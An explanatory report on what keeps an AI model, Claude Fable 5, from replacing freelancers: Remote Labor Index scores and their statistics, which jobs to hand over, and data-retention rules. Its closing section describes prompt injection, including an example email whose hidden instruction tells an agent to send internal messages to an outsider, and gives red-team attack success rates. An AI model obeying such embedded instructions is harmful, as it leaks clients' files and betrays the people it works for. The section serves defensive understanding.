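# Obstacles to using Claude Fable 5 for paid freelance work

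## The 16.1% score and the obstacles reported with it

Claude Fable 5 is an AI model from the American company Anthropic. In July 2026 it set a record on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test in which AI systems attempt freelance projects that human professionals have already completed for pay. Human evaluators judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's on 16.1% of the projects. News coverage also cited security risks, slow integration into company processes, and the need for people to check difficult work as reasons the model could not yet replace freelancers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

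Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Mythos is the company's name for its most capable tier of models, which it at first considered too dangerous to release. Fable 5 shares its base model with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but the two have different safeguards. Mythos 5 drops some restrictions, for example on cybersecurity work, and only selected partners can use it, so ordinary clients get Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw the model three days after its release. That interruption left the first RLI score incomplete.

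According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 accepts text and images, up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but produces only text. Much freelance work requires a video, a drawing or a 3D model, which Fable 5 can make only by writing code or sending commands to other programs. It does this through agent software, which gives the model tools, files and instructions so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Every RLI score therefore measures a model and its agent software together.

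### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the RLI in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe how they got them: they recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid them an average of $41 apiece for samples of jobs they had already done. That produced 550 projects, which the team checked, cleaned and cut down. A smaller group came from people whose work the team had found online, and a handful from less common kinds of work. (The paper's counts by source, 207, 33 and 7, add up to 247, so they presumably predate the last removals.)

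Each project has a brief, which is the client's written description of the job, any input files the job needs, and a reference deliverable, which is the set of finished files the professional produced. The median price was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, as reported by the freelancers. The averages are much higher, at about $633 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects cost more than $10,000 or took more than 100 hours. One client wanted a new version of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, delivered as a 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. Another supplied only a voiceover and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

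The team excluded much ordinary freelance work, including any project that required talking to the client, working in a team, or using live services that the client had set up. It also excluded work whose results take time to show, such as search engine optimization, and most legal work, because of the personal data in it. It left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the team would have learned little from them. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean toward design, 3D modeling, video, audio and architecture.

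The 16.1% score does not measure the share of all freelance work that Fable 5 can do, because it leaves out writing and client contact. Including writing would raise the score and including client contact would presumably lower it, but it is hard to say which effect is larger. The score also counts a $20 job as much as a $10,000 one. The best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only about 1.2% of the total dollar value.

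The scoring rests on human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, and found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fail by professional standards, especially in design. They settled on a single overall comparison. An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's files and the agent's, and gives one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the reference deliverable, or is of significantly lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
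2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides the score. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. If the professional's files had small defects, evaluators had to forgive similar ones in the agent's files.

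Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but when almost everything fails, people agree mostly by rejecting things. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Two other checks are more reassuring. The team re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. Two of the authors also re-judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrong rejections, which puts the rate of such errors at 5.8% or less with 95% confidence. Both checks date from 2025, when the agents' mistakes were often glaring, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. CAIS gave no new agreement rate with the 2026 results.

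### From 16.1% to 15.8%, and then to 41.3%

The July 2026 results covered three newer models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the first version of the figures on July 6 in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had scored 2.5%.

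According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 16.1% score covers only 218 of the test's 240 projects because the government restricted access to the model before evaluators could score the rest. The article puts the worst case, in which all 22 missing projects failed, at 14.6%. The counts behind these percentages are not public, but one can work them out. Thirty-five successes give 16.1% of 218 projects and 14.6% of 240.

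The Center for AI Safety later changed the 16.1% score. The revised version of its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, which fits 38 successes in 240 projects. If the earlier judgments stood, the model succeeded on 3 of the 22 late projects, or about 14%, close to its rate on the rest. The correction is minor, but 15.8% is the better figure to use.

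The same arithmetic works for the other agents on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The counts in the last column are inferred from the published rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best agent in October 2025) | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork software | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
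| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. Assuming the 240 projects are a random draw from a larger pool of similar work, the 95% interval for 38 successes is roughly 12% to 21% (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). The projects actually passed through many filters, so the true uncertainty about freelance work in general is wider. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 projects, about two and a half standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is too small to rank the two.

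A second caution is that test conditions changed as the score rose from 2.5%. The agents of 2025 had a cap of $30 per project, and those that operated a desktop had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was running Anthropic's models in Claude Code, the company's agent software for programmers, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. CAIS also added a second agent that reviewed the first agent's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which CAIS says improved results. CAIS published no run of an older model under the new conditions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from the better set-up.

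The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is cleaner because both ran in the same software, but their budgets differed. Fable 5 had $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 and the other models had $50. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so its budget covered 50% more tokens. CAIS set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them, which suggests the larger budget made little difference.

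Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, whose release TechSpot reported, and then with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting that lets the model reason for longer, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the run covered all 240 projects, 41.3% means 99 successes, and sampling luck cannot explain so large an increase from Fable 5's 38.

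It is less clear who judged those 99. Scale Labs ran the human evaluation for Fable 5, but the leaderboard that lists that model at 15.8% has no entry for Fable 5.2. The budget and agent software used for the 41.3% score are also unclear, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Most of the difference probably reflects an improvement in the model, since Fable 5 was already tested under generous conditions, but some of it may come from differences in testing.

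How useful a score of 41.3% is depends on what the client wants. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) took the recent results as a sign that AI now completes entire remote-work projects unassisted, which is true for some projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), at the research organization Epoch AI, tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on the organization's own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. These results are consistent because an employer needs acceptable work nearly every time, and even the newest score leaves more than half of the projects without acceptable work.

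### Where the reported obstacles come from

Low quality is the obstacle with the best evidence, which comes directly from the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that AI still falls short of professional quality on most projects, and it showed three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples. The engagement ring was much better than anything earlier models had produced, but up close the prongs holding the stone were rounded, low-effort work. The tree-care animation was smoother and better synchronized with the voiceover than before. For the bathroom redesign, Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan of the three models. CAIS judged that a client would not have accepted any of the three deliverables as finished work.

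Security and integration have a much weaker source. They appear in short items from the news site NewsBytes, which named security, slow multi-step processes and human oversight as the obstacles keeping Fable 5 from taking freelancers' jobs. One item attributed the first two to CAIS, but CAIS's post on the results doesn't mention security or how companies fit a model into their processes. Clark and The Decoder, who both covered the same results, don't mention the two obstacles either. No fuller article behind the NewsBytes items has been found, so the attribution to CAIS is currently unsupported.

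The need for human oversight is closer to something CAIS wrote. CAIS tried using an AI agent instead of a person to judge whether a client would accept a deliverable, and found it far too lenient with the newest models. It concluded that people still have to do the scoring. That finding is about running a test, but a client who receives a 3D model from Fable 5 faces much the same task.

The RLI could not have produced evidence about security or integration, because its design removes both. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work on clients' live services and removed personal information from the projects or replaced it with invented details. The agents worked on a separate machine with a folder of files, and in the 2025 runs they were instructed not to ask questions. They handled nothing confidential and had no company system to connect to. A model could score 100% under these conditions and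 still be unsafe with a client's customer list, or useless in a company whose files are spread across several programs.

The two obstacles may still be real, but the evidence for them has to come from somewhere other than the RLI. Some evidence already exists for long, multi-step work. In the same newsletter, Clark described OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 computer tasks that run across several programs and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them, and performance dropped sharply as the tasks grew longer. That result did not include Fable 5. The test also measures whether an agent can do the steps, while the complaint in the news items seems to be at least partly about how slowly companies change their procedures. A more capable model would not necessarily speed that up.

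### The order in which a client meets them

A client who tries to hand a paid job to Fable 5 runs into the obstacles in roughly this order, which is not the order of how well anyone has documented them:

1. Choosing the job. The overall automation rate is an average over very different kinds of work, and it gives no direct answer about the particular logo, spreadsheet or floor plan on the client's desk.
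2. Handing over the files. The client's material goes to an outside company, and the agent that works on it can run commands and open other files within its reach.
3. Connecting the agent to the systems and routines that the job depends on. A self-contained project may need none of this. Work inside a company usually does.
4. Checking the result. Someone has to open the deliverable in the right software and know what a professional would have delivered, without a reference deliverable to compare it with.
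5. Correcting or finishing the work when it falls short, as it did on about 84% of the RLI's projects, or else giving the job to a person after all.
6. Paying for it. Anthropic charges for the tokens the model uses, whether or not the client can use the result, and the hours spent on checking and repair come on top.

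## Choosing which jobs to hand over

An automation rate of 15.8% could mean that Claude Fable 5 has about a one-in-six chance of completing any given project, or that it always completes the same sixth of projects and never completes the rest. In the first case, the client may as well try every job and discard the failures. In the second, the client should find out which jobs the model can do, because rerunning a failed job would only waste money.

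Other tests suggest that the second picture is closer to the truth. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its software tasks several times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Different models also tend to fail on the same jobs. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested 16 agents on 56 video-editing jobs, 35 of which no agent completed. If each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the jobs, only about five would have gone uncompleted.

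### Ten jobs at 15.8%

If a client gives Fable 5 ten jobs, an average of 1.6 results will be acceptable. If every job has the same 15.8% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 18% (0.842 to the tenth power), and the chance of two or more acceptable results is just under half.

The same calculation works for the newer models with the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, though those rates may not be strictly comparable with the 15.8%.

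| Model | Automation rate | Acceptable results expected from ten jobs | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 1.8 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 2.1 | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 4.1 | 0.5% |

The last column is too optimistic for most clients, because their jobs resemble one another. A furniture shop, for example, might order ten product renders. The column's figures would hold for ten jobs drawn at random from the RLI, even though those projects differ in difficulty.

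As an invented example, suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on one client in five's work and 5% of the time on everyone else's. Clients would still get an average of 1.6 acceptable results from ten jobs, but the chance of getting none would be about 48%, compared with 18% if the success rate were the same for every client. Most clients would get one acceptable result or none, while those with the suitable work would get about six.

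The same example is also encouraging, because a short trial is very informative. If a client's first job succeeds, the probability that the client is in the lucky group rises from 20% to 75%. After three failures in a row, it is down to about 2%, and the client can stop. The real numbers are unknown, but the more a client's jobs resemble one another, the better the first few predict the rest. Jobs the client has already paid a person to do are good for such a trial, since the client can compare the new results with the accepted files.

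### Short jobs are not safer

The simplest rule would be to give the model the short jobs and keep the long ones for people. This rule has some support in software work. METR times experts on each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the expert's time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The method only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

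CAIS tried this analysis on the RLI and gave it up. It grouped the projects by the working times that freelancers had reported and plotted each model's success rate for each group. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. CAIS mentions music transcription and playtesting a real-time game as work that a skilled person can do quickly but the models still can't do. Current models can finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes, when a person would need hours.

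Mazeika and colleagues had working times for only 84% of the projects, or about 200, and freelancers often rounded the times. If those projects are split into four equal groups, Fable 5 has about eight successes in each, and the margin of error on each group's success rate is roughly ten percentage points either way. This margin is small enough to rule out a steep decline but not a gentle one.

A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found that success rates fell only gently as tasks got longer. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 AI models on text-based tasks from across the US economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The overall success rate was 60%, and it fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times as long. In about half of the job families,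 length had no reliable effect. However, the tasks were much easier to set up than freelance projects, because the prompt contained everything the model needed and answers could be at most 700 words. The newest models in the study also dated from 2025.

On the scale that Mertens and colleagues use, success rates fall four times as steeply with job length in METR's software data as in theirs. If Fable 5 succeeds at 15.8% of jobs of the RLI's median length, 11.5 hours, the METR slope would give about 36% for jobs of a little over an hour and 6% for jobs of 115 hours, a difference that CAIS would have noticed. The gentler slope gives about 20% and 13%, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in the RLI's results. So a client may gain a few percentage points by choosing short jobs, but most of those jobs will still fail.

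Length clearly does matter in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where 76.3% of the computer tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. A task counted as hard if five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1 on it. But most RLI projects take longer than two hours, so nearly all the variation in *OSWorld 2.0* is below the range a freelance client usually deals with. Length is also an unreliable guide for the shortest tasks, since almost half of them were hard.

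Price is no better as a guide. In the RLI, it is closely correlated with working time, so sorting by price is much the same as sorting by length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of o1, an older OpenAI model, on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. This surprised METR, because length does predict success on similar programming tests. Where length doesn't predict success, METR's explanation is that longer tasks are harder only if they have more steps that all have to go right. For example, a question about an hour-long video is not much harder than one about a minute-long video.

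For music and games, the obstacle is probably how the model takes in its material. Fable 5 can't take in sound, so it can only work on a recording through other programs. It operates graphical software by taking a screenshot, clicking, and taking another screenshot, which is too slow for a real-time game. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in video editing, where agents looked at still frames and read transcripts instead of watching the footage. Before handing over a job, a client can check whether it depends on hearing something or seeing it move.

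Clients seem to be taking small jobs away from freelancers. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, Upwork's management said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less. The article also cites a count of 2025 listings in which writing jobs fell by 32% and translation by 20%. These jobs are cheap, but they also involve text, so the type of work may explain the decline better than the price. At least half of the RLI's priced projects cost $200 or less, and Fable 5 still failed most of the test. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raises the same puzzle about everyday work, since most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still spend a good deal of time writing them.

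Less is lost when a short job fails. The client finds out sooner that the result is unusable, and a freelancer can usually redo the work before the deadline.

### What went wrong in 2025, and what goes wrong now

If length is a weak guide, the next thing to look at is how the model fails. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. They found these problems:

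- Poor quality, in 45.6% of deliverables. Some drawings looked like a child's, made of basic shapes, and some voice-overs sounded robotic.
- Incomplete work, in 35.7%. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.
- Corrupted, empty or unusable files, in 17.6%.
- Inconsistencies, in 14.8%, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

A deliverable could have several of these problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%. (Scale AI gave the same figures in its launch post as shares of failed submissions, not of all deliverables. Nearly everything failed in 2025, so it makes little difference.)

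The few successes were mostly sound effects and audio mixing, logos and advertisements, written reports, data collection, and code for interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents did well when they created something from scratch and badly when they had to edit existing material or follow a precise brief with many steps.

That list may not apply well to Fable 5. Many of the 2025 agents had separate AI tools for generating images, speech and video, and their logos came from an image generator. CAIS mentions no such tools in its set-up for Fable 5. Fable 5 may therefore be worse at an illustrated advertisement than a weaker 2025 agent with an image generator, but better at anything it can build in code. Clients would most want a breakdown of Fable 5's successes by kind of work, but CAIS has not provided one.

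The examples CAIS published in July 2026 show better animations, floor plans and 3D models. But CAIS did not count the types of failure again, so the RLI does not show how often agents still deliver broken files or incomplete videos.

*Timeline-Bench* (September 2026) offers some evidence on video editing jobs. Gupta and colleagues first checked each video's format, length and compliance with the explicit requirements of the brief. They then compared its quality with a professional edit, using AI judges whose standard they had calibrated on the votes of 43 video editors. Of the 771 runs that failed, 562 (73%) failed on quality alone. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code passed all the other tests on 49 of the 56 jobs, but only 10 of those also passed the quality test.

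When the editors preferred the professional's version, 95% of their notes praised something in it, such as its polish or choice of shots, and only 44% named a fault in the agent's version. Agents also cut between shots less often than the professionals did. The jobs and most of the models differ from those in the 2025 RLI study, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend. Still, these findings fit what CAIS saw in Fable 5's work, which was complete and plausible but not good enough to sell.

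Jobs are better candidates for handing over when the client can write down nearly everything that matters. An interactive chart that has to show the right figures for each country is a better choice than a brand video that has to feel expensive. This rule is rough. Gupta and colleagues found that the collection a job came from explained about half of the differences in difficulty. Agents matched or beat the professional in 28.7% of judgments in one collection, which included narrative scenes, but in only 6.8% in a collection of captioned videos in portrait format. Within a collection, neither the job's properties nor the editing skills it required predicted whether agents would succeed, so a client who knows the kind of work still has to try the job to find out.

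### Work the test leaves out

Many kinds of job have no score. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 18 of Upwork's categories, and others, such as bookkeeping, were eligible but had no projects. A client who needs bookkeeping can therefore infer very little from the scores of 15.8% and 41.3%.

The RLI team left out most writing because AI could already do many such jobs, so a client who needs a product description should expect better odds than the RLI's average. The team left out mobile and desktop apps because evaluators had to be able to open every deliverable in a web browser. That reason is unrelated to whether Fable 5 can write an app, and since the model is strong at code, apps may be among the better jobs to try.

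The RLI also excludes work that doesn't end with a set of files. It leaves out coaching, customer service, recruiting and project management, which consist largely of dealing with people. It also leaves out open-ended contracts, in which a freelancer stays on for months and the tasks change along the way. A client who gives Fable 5 any of this work has no evidence from the RLI about whether it will succeed or fail.

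Some work, such as search engine optimization (moving a website up in search results), takes a long time to judge, so a client can't reject it on delivery, whether a freelancer or a model did it. A client hiring a freelancer can look at earlier customers' results. Claude Fable 5 had no such record when it was released in June 2026, and Anthropic had replaced it by the autumn.

### Are the test's jobs too tidy?

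Even the work that the RLI does cover may differ from a real commission. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue this in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI of the RLI and two tests of office work, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. In all three, an agent receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone, and hands in one result. The tasks are well defined and don't include a company's policies, plans or unwritten habits. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean that AI can take over whole jobs. People would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time delegating and checking it.

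They concede that this matters less for the RLI than for the other two, because freelancers usually work with little context. A designer on Upwork often gets a page of instructions and a folder of pictures, which is similar to what the agent gets. The objection is strong against using the RLI to predict what will happen to an employee, but weaker against using it to decide whether to hand over a logo design.

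The scores at the time of the review didn't simply follow the tidiness of the supplied files either. APEX-Agents deliberately adds irrelevant files, and its best score was 30%. GDPval and the RLI supply only what the agent needs, and their best scores were 74% and 4%. Human working time doesn't explain the order any better, since it averaged 2 hours for APEX-Agents, 7 for GDPval and 29 for the RLI. The three tests are graded differently, so the comparison is rough, but the RLI's demand for video, sound and 3D models probably lowered scores more than length or mess did.

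There are still good reasons to think a real job is harder than its RLI counterpart. The RLI's briefs came from freelancers who had already finished the work, and the researchers went back to those freelancers when something was missing. The briefs may therefore include details that came up only in conversation with the client. A client writing a brief for a new job hasn't had that conversation yet and will forget things. METR also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole rather than with automatic checks.

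A client, however, can do things that the test doesn't allow, such as adding a banner size that is missing from the brief or asking for changes to a first version. The 15.8% was scored after a second agent had already sent work back for revision, but that agent had only the brief and lacked a real client's knowledge of what the work is for.

No published RLI result comes from a set-up where a client answers questions, so it is unknown how much a better brief would help Fable 5. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra about 1,900 words of general advice on editing. It completed 15 of the 56 jobs instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specific answers from a client might help more than general advice, especially where the first attempt failed because the model misunderstood the brief. They would help less where the model understood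 the brief but drew badly.

A client may also accept less than the RLI's professional standard, such as a shop that needs a plain poster by Saturday. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. The odds of success are probably better than the RLI's figure when "good enough" is all the client needs, though they may well be worse when the client is paying for a professional finish.

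## Protecting client files and limiting what the agent can reach

A client who sends files to Claude Fable 5 for a job faces four separate problems, which news coverage grouped under the word "security". Anthropic stores what the client sends. Text hidden in a file or on a web page can redirect the agent. The agent can do more than the client allowed. And the client can lose access to the model halfway through a job. A measure that helps with one problem often does nothing for the others, and occasionally makes another worse.

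### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

Agent software such as Claude Code can run on the client's own computer, but the model runs in a data center, so every file the agent reads leaves the computer as part of a prompt. Before June 2026, companies with strict confidentiality rules could ask for zero data retention, which meant Anthropic stored neither the prompt nor the answer after sending the answer back. Fable 5 came without that option, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models such as Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. If a client uses Fable 5 through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the cloud company holds the data instead of Anthropic.

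Anthropic says it stores the data because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Someone trying to get around the model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one question, and a filter that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. Automated systems scan the stored data, which Anthropic's staff can't read by default. If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It also promises not to train models on business customers' data without their permission. All of this is Anthropic's own account. Eligible organizations can get access logs and use their own encryption keys, but a small client has to rely on the company's word.

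Anthropic can also keep some data for longer than thirty days. According to its *API and data retention*, it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. Files uploaded to Anthropic's file storage stay there until the customer deletes them or they expire. For companies that use the Compliance API, which gives them records of their employees' use of Claude, Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions for six years by default.

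The new rule changed nothing for freelancers on personal plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years, or for 30 days if the user has declined to let it train on them. A freelancer who has never checked that setting may be leaving a client's files on Anthropic's servers until 2031.

A confidentiality agreement usually forbids a freelancer or agency to pass the client's files to anyone else without consent. Under a strict reading, that includes sending them to Anthropic, even if Anthropic doesn't store them. Many clients would probably tolerate a service that doesn't keep the files, as they tolerate email, but storage makes using the service harder to defend. If the agreement requires the freelancer or agency to destroy all copies when the job ends, they can't comply while a copy remains in a data center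 for another month.

Larger companies have the same problem, with more paperwork. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports hearing from more than 100 of them that a firm that adds another vendor to store its data has to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, points out that the rule overrides zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, and warns that any software supplier could switch to the new model overnight. A client who has never heard of Fable 5 could therefore have their files stored because an agency's design software started using it.

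The rules for some data prohibit using the usual tools. Anthropic has a special arrangement for US health records, but it does not cover Claude Code, the software in which the Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5 on the RLI. A clinic can use Claude Code to make a brochure, but it needs another way to make charts from patient files.

### The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal

In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, had to decide whether to test Fable 5 even though its puzzles would be stored for 30 days. The puzzles are only useful while they stay secret, since a model that has seen them in training could score well from memory. But to test a commercial model, the foundation has to send puzzles to the company that runs it. ARC Prize says its testing policy therefore requires a zero-retention agreement with every such company.

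DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions. It declined even though Anthropic promised not to train on stored data. Such a promise protects data less than not storing it would, because stored data can also leak by accident or through a break-in.

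The foundation sorts its puzzles into three levels: public ones, "semi-private" ones that it sends to AI companies under zero-retention agreements, and private ones that only a few trusted parties can see. Even with these agreements, it expects some leakage from the semi-private set over time, and it replaces its tests roughly once a year. A client can sort files similarly, sending photos for a catalogue that comes out next week to almost any service but perhaps keeping drawings for an unpatented product off all of them.

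The standoff eventually ended, and ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the oldest of the foundation's three tests and 89.2% on the next, along with scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The policy still requires zero retention, so the foundation presumably tested the models under one of the exceptions that Anthropic has since introduced. Refusing did little more than delay the foundation's testing, but a freelancer with a Friday deadline would have had to do the job by hand or with a weaker model.

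### Ways around the storage rule

Anthropic's main exception is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The monitoring data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems check it, and warnings go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer. The rollout began in fall 2026. Until it is complete, eligible companies can use the Fable models with zero retention. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this through December 31, 2026.

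Thirty-day data retention is still the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The temporary exception is for a company's "own internal business applications", and an agency that works on other people's files would have to ask whether it covers that work. Some products built on Claude may pass the exception on to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The exception is of little use to a freelancer working alone.

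An easier option is to use a model that the rule doesn't cover. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on Anthropic's list of covered models, so organizations with a zero-retention agreement can use it under that agreement. In June, the best uncovered Claude model was Opus 4.8, which had about half of Fable 5's automation rate. By the autumn, these organizations could use Opus 5.5, which is better than Fable 5. They still need an exception to use Fable 5.2 with zero retention, and using Opus 5.5 instead now means about two fewer acceptable results in every ten jobs. CX Today reports that OpenAI has announced its own system for monitoring its strongest models without keeping customers' prompts, so these organizations could also consider OpenAI's models.

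A client can also remove sensitive information from the files before sharing them. The RLI did this by replacing personal information with invented details. This works well for a spreadsheet template, which can be built using made-up customers, but badly for a floor plan, because the work can't be done without the confidential details. Someone also has to make the replacements, which takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

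### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

A language model receives the client's brief and the contents of the client's files as text or images in the same conversation, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only work on. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts an instruction in a document or web page, often where a person won't see it, and the agent follows it as if the client had written it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the example of an agent asked to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider.

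The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that can both read private files and send data out can leak them. Without access to private files, it has little to leak. Without a way to send data, it can't leak anything, though it may still spoil the work. In a freelance job, the risk usually comes from outside material, such as a supplier's catalogue or a downloaded template, rather than from the client's own files. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible source of malicious instructions.

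Most of the published test results are for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, but they seem to be a fair guide to Fable 5. In one test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced. Another Gray Swan test used 19 scenarios and attacks that had already worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 4.8% with 100 attempts, compared with 9.6% against Claude Opus 4.8 with 100 attempts.

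Anthropic also ran harder tests in which the attackers could refine their methods. The attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario in coding and in operating graphical programs, and ten in web browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are for models that reason before they answer.

| Kind of work | Mythos 5 without added safeguards | Mythos 5 with the safeguards of June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with the same safeguards |
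|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Operating graphical programs | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 6.5% (25 of 129) | 0.5% (5 of 129) |

The rows come from tests with different attacks, so they don't prove that browsing is many times as dangerous as coding. In the browser test, with the safeguards that customers had, the older Opus 4.8 did much better than Fable 5, which undercuts Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as its most robust generally available model.

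Anthropic responded with updated safeguards, and no attack on Mythos 5 then succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. That is a big improvement, but Anthropic developed the safeguards after seeing the failures and tested them on the same scenarios. Even taken at face value, zero out of 129 is compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. Claude Opus 5, released in July, also reached zero in a browser test of 129 scenarios, The Decoder reports, and Anthropic found its largest safety gains for agents in resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

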